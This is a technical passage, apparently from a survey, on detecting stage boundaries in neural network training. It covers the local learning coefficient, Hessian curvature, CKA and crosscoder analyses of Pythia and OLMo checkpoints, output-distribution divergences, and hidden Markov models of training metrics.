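Theory gives a clearer example of curvature that reflects learning. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies two-layer networks trained on targets that depend on only a few hidden directions in the input. The early gradients contain no information about some of these directions. For example, if the target is the square of the input's component along a hidden direction, positive and negative components give the same target, and their contributions to the gradient cancel. But once the early gradients have shrunk, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector partly points along the hidden direction, provided there are enough training examples per input dimension.

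Gradient descent speeds up as it moves along a direction of negative curvature, so learning can look sudden. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an eigenvalue of −0.5, the component along the eigenvector grows by 5% per step. Starting at 0.014, it takes about 60 steps to reach 0.26 but fewer than 30 more to reach 1. Montanari and Wang predict that a single-neuron network needs about 6 examples per input dimension to learn the squared component, which matches their simulations. With 17.5 examples per dimension, the neuron first overfitted and then grokked.

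The negative eigenvalue provably appears within a fixed number of early steps, but the claim that it drives the later learning rests on a heuristic argument and simulations. Tracking only the sharpness would miss this eigenvalue, because sharpness is the largest eigenvalue and this one is negative. The Lanczos method can find it, along with the eigenvector needed to check what the direction represents.

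## Does the local learning coefficient mark transitions?

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and compare the losses w² and w⁴. Both have their minimum at w = 0, where the second derivative is 2 for w² and 0 for w⁴. So w⁴ has the same Hessian there as a loss that doesn't depend on w at all. A minimum is degenerate if a small move in some direction leaves the loss unchanged or raises it by less than the usual quadratic amount. Neural networks have many such minima, because many settings of the weights produce the same outputs.

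The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures degeneracy by volume. Choose a small tolerance ε, and find how much of the weight space around the minimum has a loss within ε of the lowest value. For w² this region runs from −√ε to √ε, so its width is 2ε^(1/2). For w⁴ the width is 2ε^(1/4). Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shrinks the region 100-fold for w² but only 10-fold for w⁴. The LLC is the exponent, which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, and a lower value means more degeneracy. With many weights, the volume V of the region follows

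V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m − 1), as ε approaches 0

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number, equal to 1 in simple cases. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, also interpret λ as information: each halving of the tolerance takes about λ more bits to specify the weights.

If the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, the LLC is the sum of their contributions. A quadratic term contributes 1/2, a quartic term 1/4 and an unused weight 0, so w₁² + w₂⁴ has an LLC of 3/4. Making a term steeper changes c but not the exponent, so 100w² also has an LLC of 1/2.

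### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the weights at random and see how much the loss rises on average:

LLC estimate = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

Here w* is the checkpoint, n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the sampler avoids high losses. The sampler draws weights w with a probability proportional to

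exp(−nβ × loss(w) − (γ/2) × |w − w*|²)

where the γ term keeps the samples near the checkpoint. To get them, it repeatedly takes a gradient step on a batch of data, pulls the weights back slightly towards w* and adds random noise. If γ is 0, the average of w² under this distribution is 1/(2nβ) and the average of w⁴ is 1/(4nβ), so the formula gives exactly 1/2 and 1/4.

Lau and colleagues found the estimates accurate in deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. These networks have no nonlinear steps, and theory gives their true LLC. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses such exact formulas to benchmark samplers. Theory for nonlinear networks is less complete, although *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound on the LLC for one family of them. The true LLC is unknown for transformers. In *Differentiation and Specialization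 of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trust the ranking of their estimates but not the values.

The γ term also makes the estimate depend on curvature, which the LLC itself ignores. A quadratic direction with curvature h contributes

½ × h / (h + γ/(nβ))

instead of 1/2. In a language model discussed below, nβ was about 22 and γ was 100. At those settings a direction with a curvature of 100 contributes 0.48 and one with a curvature of 1 contributes 0.09. In practice, then, the estimate is closer to a count of the directions in which the loss curves appreciably, and it can rise because existing directions become steeper.

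### Why Bayesian learning should come in stages

The reason for expecting stages comes from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference in degenerate models. Bayesian inference gives every possible setting of the weights a probability, called the posterior, and updates it as data arrive. The probability of the region around a minimum depends on its free energy. With n examples, this is approximately

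F = n × loss + λ × ln n

and the region with the lowest free energy has almost all of the probability. The loss term grows faster than the LLC term, so a simple solution can win while data are scarce and lose to a more accurate one later.

For example, suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.48 and an LLC of 40. Their free energies are equal at about 14,360 examples. At 14,000 examples, the odds are about 600 to 1 in favour of the simpler solution, and at 15,000 they are about 100,000 to 1 in favour of the more accurate one. The posterior switches abruptly, with the loss falling and the LLC rising, even though both terms in the free energy change smoothly.

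However, this argument concerns Bayesian inference, which considers all possible weights at once. Gradient descent follows a single path and can reach a better solution only if the path leads there. The number of training steps also isn't the same as n. Hoogland and colleagues therefore use the theory as an analogy. The analogy has some support from small autoencoders (a toy model of superposition), in which both Bayesian inference and gradient descent go through rapid transitions accompanied by sudden changes in the estimated LLC.

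### From a curve to a set of boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues estimate the LLC at each checkpoint, using the same random noise and batches each time to make the curve smoother. They then fit a Gaussian process, a flexible smooth curve that treats nearby estimates as related, and calculate its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step. They place a boundary where this slope is zero. The slope crosses zero at a maximum or minimum, so these boundaries are easy to find. If the curve only levels off briefly during a rise or fall, the slope may not quite reach zero, so they accept a point where its absolute value is at a local minimum and below a set tolerance.

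They say the result is sensitive to the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether to differentiate with respect to time or log time. The choice of time scale should matter mainly for pauses. The slope in log time is the slope in ordinary time multiplied by the step number, so both are zero at the same maxima and minima. But a slope of 0.001 per step becomes 1 in log time at step 1,000 and 100 at step 100,000, so a fixed tolerance in log time is much stricter late in training.

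The sampler's settings also affect the LLC curve. Wang and colleagues re-estimated the curve for the same kind of language model on several other datasets. The fall between steps 6,500 and 8,500 moved to between steps 5,500 and 8,000 on some datasets and flattened out on others. They attribute this mostly to raising nβ from 23 to 30, not to the datasets.

### The language model and the regression model

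Hoogland and colleagues applied the procedure to two transformers. One was a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million weights, trained on varied text. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned in-context linear regression, where each sequence contains input-output pairs related by a hidden linear rule plus noise. The rule is new in every sequence, so the model has to infer it from the earlier pairs.

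| Stage | Steps | Main changes found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Starts using token positions; learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form; predictions late in a text improve |
| LM5 | from 17,000 | None found |
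| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs, which is zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the earlier pairs |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the last normalisation layer go to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |
| LR5 | from 320,000 | None found |

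Some of the boundaries closely match changes in the models' behavior. The language model's predictions were closest to the frequencies of two-token sequences around the boundary at step 900, and removing its position information had almost no effect until then. In the regression model, the average squared prediction was lowest just after step 1,000. The boundary at step 8,500 is less distinct, because attention to the previous token increased throughout both LM3 and LM4. The heads that would form the induction circuit had also begun to connect during LM2, before this was visible in their attention patterns.

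The researchers identified the boundaries first and then looked for changes that coincided with them. With enough measurements, some will change near almost any boundary. The paper doesn't count the major changes that fell in the middle of a stage. That count would help readers judge how much of the agreement is due to chance.

The boundaries recur across training runs. Hoogland and colleagues trained each model with five seeds. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, and in three of them LM5 split into further stages. The researchers draw no conclusions from these splits because the estimates are noisy late in training. All five regression models went through LR1 to LR5, with very little variation between seeds.

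The free-energy example predicts a rising LLC, but the LLC fell during stage LM3 and fell strikingly during stages LR3 and LR4. In the regression model, the weights that went to zero may explain part of the fall, since the output no longer depends on many of the weights feeding into them. The falls don't contradict the theory, because a lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy. But Hoogland and colleagues say a full explanation is still missing.

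### Does the Hessian miss these boundaries?

Hoogland and colleagues also tracked two measures of curvature in the regression model, the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, and report that these revealed only one of the four boundaries. Curvature and the LLC rose together early in LR2, but curvature started falling at about step 20,000, while the LLC kept rising until step 40,000. Curvature began to rise again at about step 120,000, close to the boundary at 126,000.

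This comparison favours the LLC because its boundaries come from the LLC. If the reference were the Hessian's turning points, the LLC would miss the one at step 20,000. A fairer test would date changes in behaviour or structure separately and check both measures against those dates. The total loss would also do well here, since it clearly shows the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000.

The Hessian trace and the LLC agree better in the language model, where Wang and colleagues found that they identified similar stages. The two were correlated during LM1, LM2 and LM5, but less reliably during LM3 and LM4, when the induction circuit forms. The LLC may therefore provide additional information about that transition, but the evidence doesn't support a general claim that Hessian statistics miss stage boundaries.

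### The LLC of a single attention head

An LLC for the whole network can't show which part of it changed. To find out, Wang and colleagues perturbed the weights of one attention head at a time while holding the others fixed. The LLC curves of the language model's 16 heads started out similar and then diverged. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape alone, the groups matched the categories they had assigned from the heads' behaviour, such as induction heads and previous-token heads. In the second layer, the heads with higher LLCs had memorised more short sequences of tokens.

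They also varied the data used to measure the loss. At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary training text, but one had a much higher LLC on computer code. Removing that head mainly harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which supports the idea that it had specialised.

This approach also led them to a change the original study had not found. They measured each head's LLC on data generated by a one-layer model, which contain only patterns simple enough for such a model to learn. From around LM3, these LLCs fell relative to those on ordinary text, even in first-layer heads that seemed to do the same job throughout training. The researchers suspected that these heads were giving up simple sequences to support heads in the second layer. Tests that removed or replaced the heads' outputs supported this for one second-layer head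 that matches brackets. By the end of training, it depended on the first-layer heads for nested brackets but hardly at all for unnested ones.

Some of this reorganisation took place during LM5, the stage in which Hoogland and colleagues had found no significant changes. A stage with no known event may be one that nobody has examined closely enough. But finding this circuit required a guess about what the heads were forgetting, so the method was less skill-agnostic than tracking a single LLC curve.

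### Checkpoints that are not at a minimum

The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is rarely at one. The sampler can therefore drift downhill to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint. For example, on a constant slope with a gradient of length g, the estimate is −(nβ)²g²/γ. With nβ = 22 and γ = 100, a gradient of length 1 gives about −5, although a true LLC can't be negative. If the gradient shrinks during training, the estimate can rise without any change in degeneracy.

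A larger γ reduces this error by keeping the samples closer to the checkpoint, but also makes the estimate more dependent on curvature. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training when γ is large enough. They have no theory to explain why, but suggest the sampler may be measuring the LLC of another function for which the checkpoint is at equilibrium. Stability makes the curve usable as an empirical signal, but isn't evidence that the curve shows the LLC as defined.

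The training setup can also affect the estimates. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLCs. They compared separate runs, but the results suggest that changing the learning rate partway through a run could change the slope of the LLC curve and create a spurious boundary.

### How discrete are the stages?

A smooth curve can have a turning point even when nothing changes abruptly. Suppose one gradual process raises the LLC at a constant rate, and another lowers it at a rate that slowly increases. The curve peaks when the two rates are equal, and the procedure places a boundary there. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be gradual, separated only by brief pauses, and describe the match between their stages and the changes inside the models as rough. The LLC curve gives better evidence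 of a transition if it bends sharply and a separate measure changes quickly at the same time.

Barez and colleagues also object that the evidence for the LLC is largely retrospective. Researchers have matched its changes to known events after training, but nobody has yet shown that it can predict a transition. An analyst who only wants to date past transitions doesn't need predictions, but still needs to know how often the LLC changes when nothing else does. Matching boundaries to events afterwards doesn't provide that rate.

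### Tests on known solutions

Two later studies used tasks in which the researchers could describe the competing solutions in advance. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained models with 2.65 million weights on linear regression tasks whose hidden rules came from a fixed set of M. A model can memorise the M rules or use ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules. For M between 16 and 128, the models first approached ridge regression and then moved to memorisation.

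The free-energy argument explains this order if memorisation has a lower loss but a higher LLC. Among the fully trained models that memorised, the LLC increased with M and overtook that of ridge regression at about the M at which the detour first appeared. For M of 362 or more, however, the models never left ridge regression, although by this argument they eventually should. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the training was too short, the models were too small, or gradient descent differs from Bayesian inference here. They estimated the LLC only at the end of training, so their results support the explanation but do not test whether the LLC can be used to date transitions.

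*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* tracks the LLC through training. Its agent is a mouse looking for cheese in a grid, and in some training episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner. The agent first moves up or left at random, then heads for that corner and collects the cheese if it is on the way, and finally goes straight to the cheese wherever it is. The paper identifies these phases from the agent's behaviour, so their timing doesn't depend on the LLC. Over 25 runs, the LLC averaged 28 (standard deviation 6) in the first phase, 126 (47) in the second and 329 (85) in the third. It rose quickly at the transitions, while regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward, fell.

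This is the clearest evidence that the LLC changes at independently dated transitions, but an analyst wouldn't need the LLC to find these transitions because they are also visible in the regret. The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, because the researchers chose the settings for these 25 runs to get as many runs as possible with both transitions. The researchers also extend the free-energy argument to reinforcement learning, but call its connection to gradient descent an open challenge.

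The two approaches also treat a steep rise in the LLC differently. In the grid experiment it separates two phases, whereas Hoogland and colleagues count it as a stage in itself. Their procedure would mark the beginning and end of each jump in the grid experiment, and might also divide the last phase. In every run, the LLC declined gradually during that phase while the agent's behaviour hardly changed. The paper attributes this decline to the network settling into a simpler representation of the same policy.

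## Do representations and outputs change at identifiable moments?

In the grid experiment, the LLC kept declining after the agent's behaviour had settled, so a network may reorganise internally while acting much as before. To look for such changes, an analyst can run the same inputs through every checkpoint, compare the activations, and then check whether the outputs changed too. Neither comparison requires a description of a skill, but the analyst has to choose the inputs.

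### Comparing activations at two checkpoints

Suppose a and b are one layer's activations for the same input at two checkpoints. Their cosine similarity is

cosine = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. Analysts usually average it over many inputs. The measure assumes that each entry refers to the same neuron in both vectors, which holds for checkpoints of one run but not for networks trained from different seeds.

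Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this assumption by comparing how each checkpoint arranges the inputs relative to one another. The analyst first subtracts the average activation at each checkpoint. Then K(i, j) is the inner product of the first checkpoint's activations for inputs i and j, and L(i, j) is the same for the second checkpoint. As *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) explains, the two tables agree if inputs that are close together in one set of representations are also close together in the other. The linear version of CKA is

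CKA = (sum of K(i, j) × L(i, j)) / √(sum of K(i, j)² × sum of L(i, j)²)

which is the cosine similarity of the two tables. Here are four inputs and a layer with two neurons:

| Input | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| C | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| D | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

The average cosine similarity to checkpoint 1 is 0 at checkpoints 2 and 3. CKA is 1 at checkpoint 2, where all activations have rotated together and the network still groups A with B. CKA is 0 at checkpoint 3, where the network groups A with C instead.

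CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. If a layer uses two directions and the first has 100 times the variance of the second, replacing the second with something unrelated lowers CKA only to 0.9999. A new feature can therefore form with almost no change in CKA. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that CKA doesn't identify which features two networks share. CKA also overstates similarity when there are few inputs. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, two unrelated sets of random activations score about 0.91, which is why some papers use a debiased version.

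Cosine similarity can also be too high, because activations often share a large average. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once their average, (10, 0), is subtracted.

The choice of layer matters for both measures. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work that used CKA to show that fine-tuning BERT changed mainly its top layers. An analyst who looked only at the lower layers would have seen little change.

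### Stages as blocks

To look for stages, the analyst compares every checkpoint with every other and arranges the results in a matrix. Suppose an activation vector points at 0°, 5°, 10°, 70°, 75° and 80° at six successive checkpoints. The cosine similarities are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
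| 3 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two blocks of high values are the stages, and the boundary lies between checkpoints 3 and 4. If the vector turned by a steady 16° between consecutive checkpoints, the first and last checkpoints would still have a similarity of 0.17, but all neighbouring pairs would have a similarity of 0.96. The matrix would then show a band along the diagonal that fades evenly, with no blocks. Uneven gaps between checkpoints can make such a band look like blocks.

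Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, made matrices like this for three language models with about 1 billion weights each. They averaged the cosine similarity of middle-layer activations over sentences from a grammar test, and plotted accuracy on that test alongside. The test measures whether a model gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

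In Pythia-1B, the main change took place between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000 of 143,000. Accuracy rose from near chance, about 50%, to above 90%, and the activations became quite different from those of the earlier, nearly random checkpoints. A smaller bend at 1 billion tokens suggests that the model learned agreement with irregular plurals before it could handle a distracting clause between subject and verb.

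OLMo-1B's changes were more staggered. Accuracy and similarity both rose at 2 billion tokens, a second adjustment followed at 4 billion, and the model consolidated near 33 billion. After that, accuracy mostly levelled off, but the activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion tokens.

These boundaries depend on the skill being tested. Bayazit and colleagues selected their checkpoints using both the similarity plot and the plot of accuracy on a grammar test, and even the similarity plot shows only how the models represent sentences from such a test. The later changes in OLMo-1B are better evidence that similarity adds information, because they barely appear in the accuracy curve.

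### What a crosscoder adds

A similarity matrix can show that the activations changed, but not what changed in them. To find out, Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders, which describe the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. Ideally, each feature is a recognisable pattern, such as plural nouns. For each input, the crosscoder combines the activations x_c from all the checkpoints c into one set of feature strengths f, and then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from f:

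f = ReLU(sum over c of E_c x_c + b)

reconstruction of x_c = D_c f + b_c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b and b_c are constants, and E_c and D_c are matrices fitted separately for each checkpoint. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each active feature, proportional to the length of its column in D_c. If a feature doesn't help to reconstruct a checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its column, so the column's length measures how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. If the lengths are 0.2 at one checkpoint and 0.6 at another, the second has 75% of the feature's total strength.

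A feature can be present without affecting the task, so Bayazit and colleagues also estimated how much removing each feature would change the model's preference for the correct verb. In Pythia-1B, a feature that detected the word fragment "-ans" had 53% of its total effect at 1 billion tokens and 15% at 286 billion. A detector for plural nouns that refer to people had 68% of its effect at 4 billion, and one for prepositions had 99% at 286 billion. Many features mattered mainly at 4 billion or mainly at 286 billion tokens, although accuracy was about the same at both.

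This explains a boundary but doesn't locate it, because the crosscoder covers only the two or three checkpoints the analyst has already picked. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on this choice. A three-checkpoint crosscoder took them about 12 hours on one high-end GPU.

A crosscoder trained on more checkpoints can also find boundaries. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using general text, and plotted each feature's column length through training. Some features were present from random initialization, and most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Feature directions also turned sharply at about that step, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. A cosine similarity matrix should show such a turn, but CKA would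 miss it if all the directions rotated together.

Ge and colleagues suggest that the model first learns how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and only then builds distinct features. In support, they found that the model's predictions came close to those frequencies early in training, while the loss was falling fastest. Some features did not form abruptly. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction features in Pythia-6.9B were spread over steps 10,000 to 100,000, a much wider range than the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form.

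The date of the turn is approximate because Pythia has checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 but none in between. The column lengths seem reliable, since when Ge and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect each feature from a checkpoint's activations, its error was lower where the column was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. They also found that the crosscoder occasionally splits one feature into two similar ones. If the two were strong at different checkpoints, a single lasting feature would look like one feature vanishing and another replacing it.

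### The spread of the representations

An analyst can also summarise each checkpoint separately by how many directions its activations occupy, rather than comparing checkpoints in pairs. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses the last layer's activation for the last token of each of 15,000 texts. It computes the covariance matrix of these activations and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one direction. One measure based on them, RankMe, is the effective rank used earlier for weight matrices, calculated here from each eigenvalue's share of the total variance. Another, αReQ, is the exponent α in λ_i ∝ i^(−α). A higher α means that the variance is concentrated in fewer directions.

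Li and colleagues found three phases in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights and in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion:

| Phase | Name in the paper | RankMe | What happens in Pythia at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | warmup | falls quickly | The learning rate is rising |
| Expansion | entropy-seeking | grows two- to threefold | Predictions come to match short word sequences in the training data |
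| Contraction | compression-seeking | falls | Accuracy on factual questions rises sharply |

To measure the match with short sequences, they correlated each model's probabilities with those of a simple predictor. The predictor looks up the longest matching string in the training data and counts what came next. The correlation peaked late in the expansion and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in the second and third phases, but accuracy on TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce a fact, improved mostly in the third.

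The boundaries are the turning points of a curve, so, as with the LLC, they don't prove that anything changed abruptly. There can also be more than three phases, since OLMo-2 7B's representations appear to expand and contract again late in training. Li and colleagues describe the links to behaviour as mainly correlational. They reproduced the three phases in a small linear model, but only when some classes were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, with tokens as the classes.

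In one of their checks, keeping only the ten directions with the most variance cut Pythia-1B's SciQ accuracy from 84% to 23%, while removing the leading directions made little difference. So much of the information the model needs for this task is in lower-variance directions, which have little effect on CKA.

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured the share of activation variance that lies between broad categories of tokens. In Pythia, this share stayed near 3% until step 16, rose sharply between steps 32 and 64, and peaked at 15–21% within the first 512 steps. It then fell to about 6% and partly recovered in four of six model sizes. The rise occurred in the same window in every model size with enough checkpoints to show it. But the categories came from the final checkpoint, so the measure could miss temporary groupings.

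Abrahao also describes two ways to get a curve that can't show a transition. First, if the averages of K categories are centred and equally long, the mean cosine between them is always −1/(K − 1), or −0.11 for ten categories, whatever the network has learned. Second, the checkpoints may be loaded incorrectly. Pythia-2.8B appeared not to change during training because the software had loaded the final weights for all eight checkpoints. Comparing hashes of each checkpoint's weights catches this mistake.

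### Comparing output distributions

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, look for boundaries in the text that a model generates. Each point halfway between two neighbouring checkpoints is a candidate boundary. For a given prompt, p is the average distribution over outputs at the L checkpoints before the candidate, and q is the average at the L checkpoints after it. The distance between them is an f-divergence:

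D(p, q) = sum over outputs x of q(x) × f(p(x) / q(x))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(r) = ½|1 − r| gives the total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ × sum over outputs x of |p(x) − q(x)|

Suppose a model can give three outputs, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before a candidate boundary and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 after it. The total variation distance between the two distributions is ½(0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4. If a single output is equally likely to come from either side, the best guess about which side it came from is right (1 + 0.4)/2 = 70% of the time. Boundaries are the points in training where this distance reaches a local peak.

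For most of their results, Arnold and colleagues used a smoother f-divergence, ½ × sum of (p − q)²/(p + q), which gives 0.23 in this example. They could not list every possible output of a real model, so they sampled texts from the checkpoints on both sides and used the exact probabilities each checkpoint assigns to those texts.

With L = 1 and a small gap δ between checkpoints, the smoother distance is approximately

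D ≈ ½ × f″(1) × F × δ²

Here F is the Fisher information with respect to the training step, which measures how fast the output distribution is changing. The Fisher information in the BERT study instead concerns changes to the weights. If the probability of one of two outputs rises from 0.50 to 0.52, the smoother distance is 0.0004, and halving the change reduces it to 0.0001. The approximation doesn't apply to total variation, because its f has a kink at 1. Halving the same change reduces total variation only from 0.02 to 0.01. With either measure, distances are comparable only between equally spaced checkpoints.

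The window length L determines which changes stand out. If the outputs change by a total variation distance of 0.6 at a single checkpoint and then revert, L = 1 gives a distance of 0.6 on both sides of that checkpoint. With L = 6, the changed checkpoint makes up one-sixth of an average, so the distance is 0.1. A lasting change of the same size gives 0.6 with either window length. But a long window blurs changes that come close together.

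Arnold and colleagues first tested the method on finished models by varying a number in the prompt instead of the training step. When they asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, whether a number was larger than 42, the distance peaked around 42, as expected. When the prompt was just the number, all the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021. Arnold and colleagues attribute this change in output to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, rather than to knowledge about dates. Pythia's tokenizer turns numbers just below 2021 into one token, and those from 2021 on into two. Models from the Llama and Mistral families, whose tokenizers don't treat common numbers differently, had no such peak. The tokenizer stays fixed during a training run, so it wouldn't create this particular boundary between checkpoints, but other formatting details could affect how a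 prompt's outputs change.

### Output changes during Pythia's training

To study training, Arnold and colleagues compared checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, using 20 passages of web text and seven very short prompts, such as "I" and "?". The model was Pythia-70M, according to Arnold's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Phase Transitions* (2025), which revisits the experiment. They also measured how the distribution of weights in each layer changed, and found that different layers changed fastest at about steps 20,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 80,000. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* had reported a fairly sudden change in the shape of the weight distribution at about step 20,000 in every Pythia model examined.

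With L = 6, the outputs changed most at the start of training. There was also a small peak around step 80,000, when the weights of one layer were changing quickly. With L = 1, the short prompts gave clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, and some prompts peaked at times when others did not. Arnold and colleagues interpret the differences between prompts as a sign that the model learns different behaviours at different times.

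However, the three shared peaks were outliers. At each one, the outputs changed at a single checkpoint and then went back almost to where they had been, so the peaks don't separate two stages. The thesis concludes that the weight changes in the middle of training don't seem to affect the outputs drastically, and suggests that they may reflect brief instabilities. A peak for a single prompt could also be an outlier. To check, an analyst can test whether the outputs differ between the checkpoints just before and just after the unusual one.

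The experiment also reveals little about early training, because the thesis excludes candidate boundaries with fewer than L checkpoints on either side. With L = 6, the earliest possible boundary is at about step 5,500. Most of the changes that the activation studies found in Pythia had begun by then.

### Comparing outputs across seeds

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) covers the early steps by comparing models trained from different seeds at the same step. The comparison uses five seeds of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights. The distance between two models is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over next tokens of p × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities the two models assign to each token. It is averaged over pairs of seeds and about 4,700 tokens of text. Because both models are at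 the same step, gaps between checkpoints limit how precisely changes can be dated but don't affect the distances.

The distance between the models hardly changed until about step 16, while they all still gave nearly equal probability to every token. It fell sharply between steps 16 and 256, as the models learned how common each token is, and rose sharply between steps 256 and 2,000, as they began to use context in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The loss fell throughout, so it did not show that the models were moving apart. The boundary at step 2,000 coincided with an improvement in in-context learning, which Fehlauer and colleagues link to induction heads.

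All five seeds used the same learning-rate schedule, which could have caused some of these boundaries. Fehlauer and colleagues attribute the lack of change before step 16 to the low learning rate at the start of warm-up, and warn that warm-up may also have affected the later phases. Li and colleagues' collapse phase also coincides with the rise in the learning rate, so warm-up may have affected it too.

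*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) measures how well a token's overall frequency and other simple statistics predict the probability that a model gives it during training. The phases, including a sharp early rise in the influence of token frequency, are clear and consistent across Pythia and several models with other architectures and training data. But they begin at different steps in different models, and the number of tokens seen doesn't explain the timing any better than the number of steps. The models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, generally entered each phase in fewer steps than Pythia, although they saw only a quarter as many tokens per step.

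## What does a hidden Markov model add to a set of training metrics?

Norms, spectra, curvature and outputs can give different boundaries for the same run, and an analyst who plots them separately has to judge by eye which changes belong together. A hidden Markov model (HMM) describes several metrics at once and assigns every checkpoint to one of a few states. A boundary is any point where the state changes. If the analyst fits one model to many runs, the runs can also be compared using the same set of states.

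### How the model works

An HMM assumes that the metrics at each checkpoint depend on a hidden state. The transition matrix gives the probability of each state at the next checkpoint, given the current state. The emission distribution describes the likely metric values in each state. In a Gaussian HMM, this is a normal distribution with a mean for each metric and a covariance matrix, which describes how much the metrics vary and which of them vary together. The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current one and that, given the states, the metrics at different checkpoints are independent.

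Suppose one metric averages 0 in state A and 2 in state B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and a run has a 90% chance of staying in its current state at each checkpoint. The run is in A, and the next three readings are all 1.5. Each reading is about 2.7 times as likely in B as in A. But switches are rare, so the probability of B is only 23% after the first reading. It rises to 52% after the second and 74% after the third. A change therefore usually has to last more than one checkpoint before the model marks a boundary.

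Analysts usually fit the model with the Baum–Welch algorithm, which starts from a guess and repeats two steps:

1. Use the current model to calculate the probability of each state at every checkpoint, taking into account the readings before and after it.
2. Use these probabilities as weights to re-estimate each state's mean and covariance, and re-estimate the transition matrix from the expected number of moves between states.

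Each round of the fitting algorithm never lowers the likelihood, which is the probability density of the data under the model. But the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall, so analysts run it from several random starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) used 150 starting points for each fit in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*.

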